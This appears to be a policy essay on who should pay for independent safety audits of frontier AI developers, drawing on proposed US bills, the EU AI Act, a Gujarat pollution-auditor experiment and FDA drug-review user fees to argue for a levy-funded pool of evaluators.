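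The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system and read some documents | Anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Interview staff, read internal records and repeat some of the company's tests | Long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
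| 3 | Several years | Examine any model or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Inspect sites at short notice and verify the hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible, and they stress that the costs are guesses.

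Doctors and virologists would mostly work as subcontractors. A lead auditor would bring in specialists where it lacked the expertise and take responsibility for the whole report.

If six developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, the $6 million would pay for about 17 full-time technical staff at the $350,000 each that IFP estimated for the US testing centre. At $5 million per developer, the $30 million would pay for about 86. Many of them would be AI engineers and security specialists, so audits alone would fund few experts in medicine or virology.

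### Few auditors and few clients

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The field could probably provide the lower levels of audit for everyone, but not the highest.

One proposal for enlarging the pool of auditors is an accreditation programme with specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. Graduate students, postdocs and professors could take extra training and earn money from audits alongside their research.

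Auditors also need enough clients to be able to lose one. In finance, a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor paid equally by six AI developers, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each, and would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other work.

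Many suitable experts own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Others could own shares and still help with the audit if they disclosed them, because a stricter rule might leave too few experts.

Today philanthropy and AI companies pay most evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the result, but recognise that an auditor paid this way would still hope for another contract. They say that from level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay. They list insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy as possible sources, without choosing between them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that sell or conduct evaluations. These organisations would gain if audits were required, though a levy would take away their power to negotiate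 fees.

### Duties that already exist

The European Union imposes the clearest duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and give the AI Office's evaluators access. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to make it easier to show that they comply. Signatories must get independent evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this applies only to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. A shortage of experts can therefore exempt a developer from the requirement. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026.

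California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but it does not require an outside audit. Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the law is already in force and carries penalties.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will presumably hire from the same few organisations.

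### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would assign the testing to different people.

| Bill | Who tests | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Emergency blocks, but no binding federal safety standards |
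| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, blocks on release and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would create government jobs for experts, while the other two would create business for private evaluators. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that competing evaluators would improve their methods because the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Competition could also lower quality if developers choose the evaluator.

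The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan has since revised, had two main levels of duty, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. At $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, it would also have to retain a licensed organisation to continuously judge whether its safeguards were adequate. That organisation would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government. Congress's audit office would report every year on the market for evaluators and on their independence.

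The second duty would create more demand for domain experts. Someone with a compliance background can check whether a company held the meetings its framework promised, but it takes a biologist to judge whether its safeguards would stop someone trying to make a virus.

It is still unsettled who would pay for the audits. Roll Call reported that an earlier draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the US testing centre, plus the fees the centre collected for licensing evaluators. Evaluators would pay these fees to the government, so the fees would add to the cost of an audit without making the auditor less dependent on the developer. The summary of the July bill describes no fee, and neither does Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three later bills.

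### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who cheated. Although these rules looked strict, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors apparently no longer took all of them.

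*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system for two years with the regulator's help. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned half the plants in each region to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
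|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat fee that covered proper measurements |
| Checks | Very little oversight | An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay linked to accuracy from the second year |

To find out how often auditors lied under the old system, the researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of those plants. They found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, such false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of 80%.

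About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

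Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the pool paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding better auditors. The result also suggests that accreditation, which Gujarat already had, can do little if auditors lose clients by reporting honestly.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Random assignment meant a plant could no longer dismiss an honest auditor. The flat fee covered real measurements and gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off, while repeat visits made it riskier to invent a number. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own, but it comes from comparing the two years, and other things could have changed between them. A government that copied only the central pool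 might get much less benefit.

### Repeating an AI audit

A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a biologist's judgement. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but two virologists may disagree in good faith about whether a model's advice would help an attacker. The repeat check would work best on the parts of an audit that produce a definite answer, such as whether a filter blocks a particular set of requests.

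A regulator could check the rest by planting faults. For example, it could have a developer supply a version of its model with a hidden weakness and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical contract, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Repeat visits were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies without anyone changing it.

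Random assignment also does less to protect auditors' independence in a small industry. In Gujarat, an auditor who annoyed one factory had hundreds of other possible clients, but an AI auditor would soon deal with the same six developers again and might hope to work for one of them. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish factories, and an honest audit of an AI developer may change very little if nothing happens to the developer after a bad report.

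### Fees that drug companies pay

An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the late 1980s the agency had too few reviewers, and companies and patients, particularly people with AIDS, were waiting years for decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. It now typically has ten months to review a standard application and six to review an urgent one. For most new drugs, that period starts after a two-month initial check.

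Congress renews the law every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate its terms. The law sets a total to collect each year and adjusts it for inflation and workload. Since 2018, a fifth of the total has come from fees on new applications and the rest from annual fees on drugs already on the market. In the 2025 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data and about $404,000 for each approved product. A small company usually pays nothing for its first application. Companies pay the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps up its own funding for the agency.

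The number of staff reviewing drugs roughly doubled over the first fifteen years or so. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that staff size explained the faster reviews, and that it made no difference whether fees or taxes paid the staff. A levy can therefore buy capacity, but so can an ordinary budget if legislators are willing to provide one every year.

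### Speed, safety and influence

Critics argue that the deadlines made reviews less careful. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a severe warning. The FDA disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a later analysis. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would explain some of the pattern.

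Faster approval also saves lives when the drugs work. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. On those figures the programme did far more good than harm. But people who took the unsafe drugs did not choose that trade-off, and better-staffed reviews without tight deadlines might have brought most of the benefit with less harm.

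The deadlines came from negotiations over fees, where the industry's influence is easiest to see. Fees now pay for around two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, so the agency can't easily walk away from those negotiations. The industry also had a say in how the fees were spent. Until 2002, the FDA could use them to speed up decisions but not to monitor drugs after approval and find out whether those decisions had been right.

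Individual reviewers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with companies. Bien and Prasad (2016) traced the careers of the FDA's cancer-drug reviewers and found that more than half of those who left the agency went on to work or consult for the industry. This does not prove that they had been lenient, but a central pool evidently does not remove the hope of a better-paid job.

### What a levy on AI developers might pay for

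A levy of $75 million a year could pay for 500 domain experts to test AI one day a week, 100 full-time technical staff, and repeats of some of the tests. The experts would cost $36 million at $72,000 each, which is what a doctor could earn in a year for this work on the best-paying platform. The technical staff would cost $35 million at $350,000 each, and the repeat tests would cost $4 million.

Developers could easily afford the levy. If six companies each spent just enough to reach the FRONTIER Act's top level, about $3.3 billion a year, the levy would cost less than 0.4% of their combined spending on AI. It would pay for several times as many people as six separate level 2 audits, because it would fund both the tests and experts who stay in practice between them.

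How developers are charged affects how steady the experts' work is. A fee for each new model would raise a lot of money in a busy year and little in a quiet one, and developers could avoid it by calling a new model an update. An annual charge based on spending would be steadier, like the fees on drugs already on the market. The law should fix the total for several years so that developers cannot threaten to withhold money after a bad report.

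An independent body would then assign the experts and pay them from the levy, so they would not depend on a developer's money as Epoch AI depended on OpenAI's for FrontierMath. Developers would still know the subject best and would lobby over the size of the levy, but they should have no say in who tests their models. The body should also be free to spend the money on systems already in use. The FDA at first could not spend its industry fees on drugs already on the market.

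Developers will want deadlines in return, since a delayed release can cost far more than the levy. OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, published in June 2026, would require a test before release. But, as Khan points out, the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the test was not finished in time. Under that rule, a developer would gain from an understaffed evaluator. A fairer deadline would keep the model off the market until the test was complete but oblige the government to hire more staff if tests were often late.

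### Paperwork, small firms and the shortage

An audit mandate may produce paperwork instead of skilled judgement. Khan notes that the annual audit in OpenAI's plan would test whether a developer complied with its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become box-ticking. A levy makes this less likely if it pays for experts to examine models directly, and if the regulator publishes how many planted faults each evaluator found. Even then, the work could become mostly paperwork, because forms are easier to check than expertise.

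A fixed charge would burden small firms most. For a startup that spends $5 million a year on AI, even the cheapest audit, at $300,000, would equal 6% of that spending. Khan calls such requirements a "tollbooth" for startups about to enter the frontier group. A levy at the same rate as the six large companies pay would cost the startup less than $19,000, and a law could exempt it altogether, as the FDA waives its fee for a small company's first drug. But a small developer can still build a dangerous model, so the levy should pay for testing wherever the danger is, including at companies that contribute nothing.

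The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix by law. If a new body hired 100 technical staff in its first year, it would take many of them from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and raise pay across the field. Goolsbee found a similar effect on pay when defence spending rose. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a single government team might be quicker to set up than a private industry of certified assessors. There would also be less competition for staff, but a single team is likelier to have blind spots, and politicians could weaken it all at once.

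The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures by 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem because AI is moving so fast. If the government collected the levy from the start of that period, before the tests become compulsory, it could use the delay to train practising virologists and doctors to test models.

Neither Gujarat's pool nor the FDA's fees were meant to train new experts. The FDA was able to double its number of reviewers because medical schools and universities were already training doctors, chemists and statisticians for other employers. If AI reduces the number of those jobs, a levy will have to pay for training as well as testing. A tenth of the $75 million would support 75 trainees at $100,000 a year each, ideally in hospitals and laboratories where they also treat patients or run experiments.
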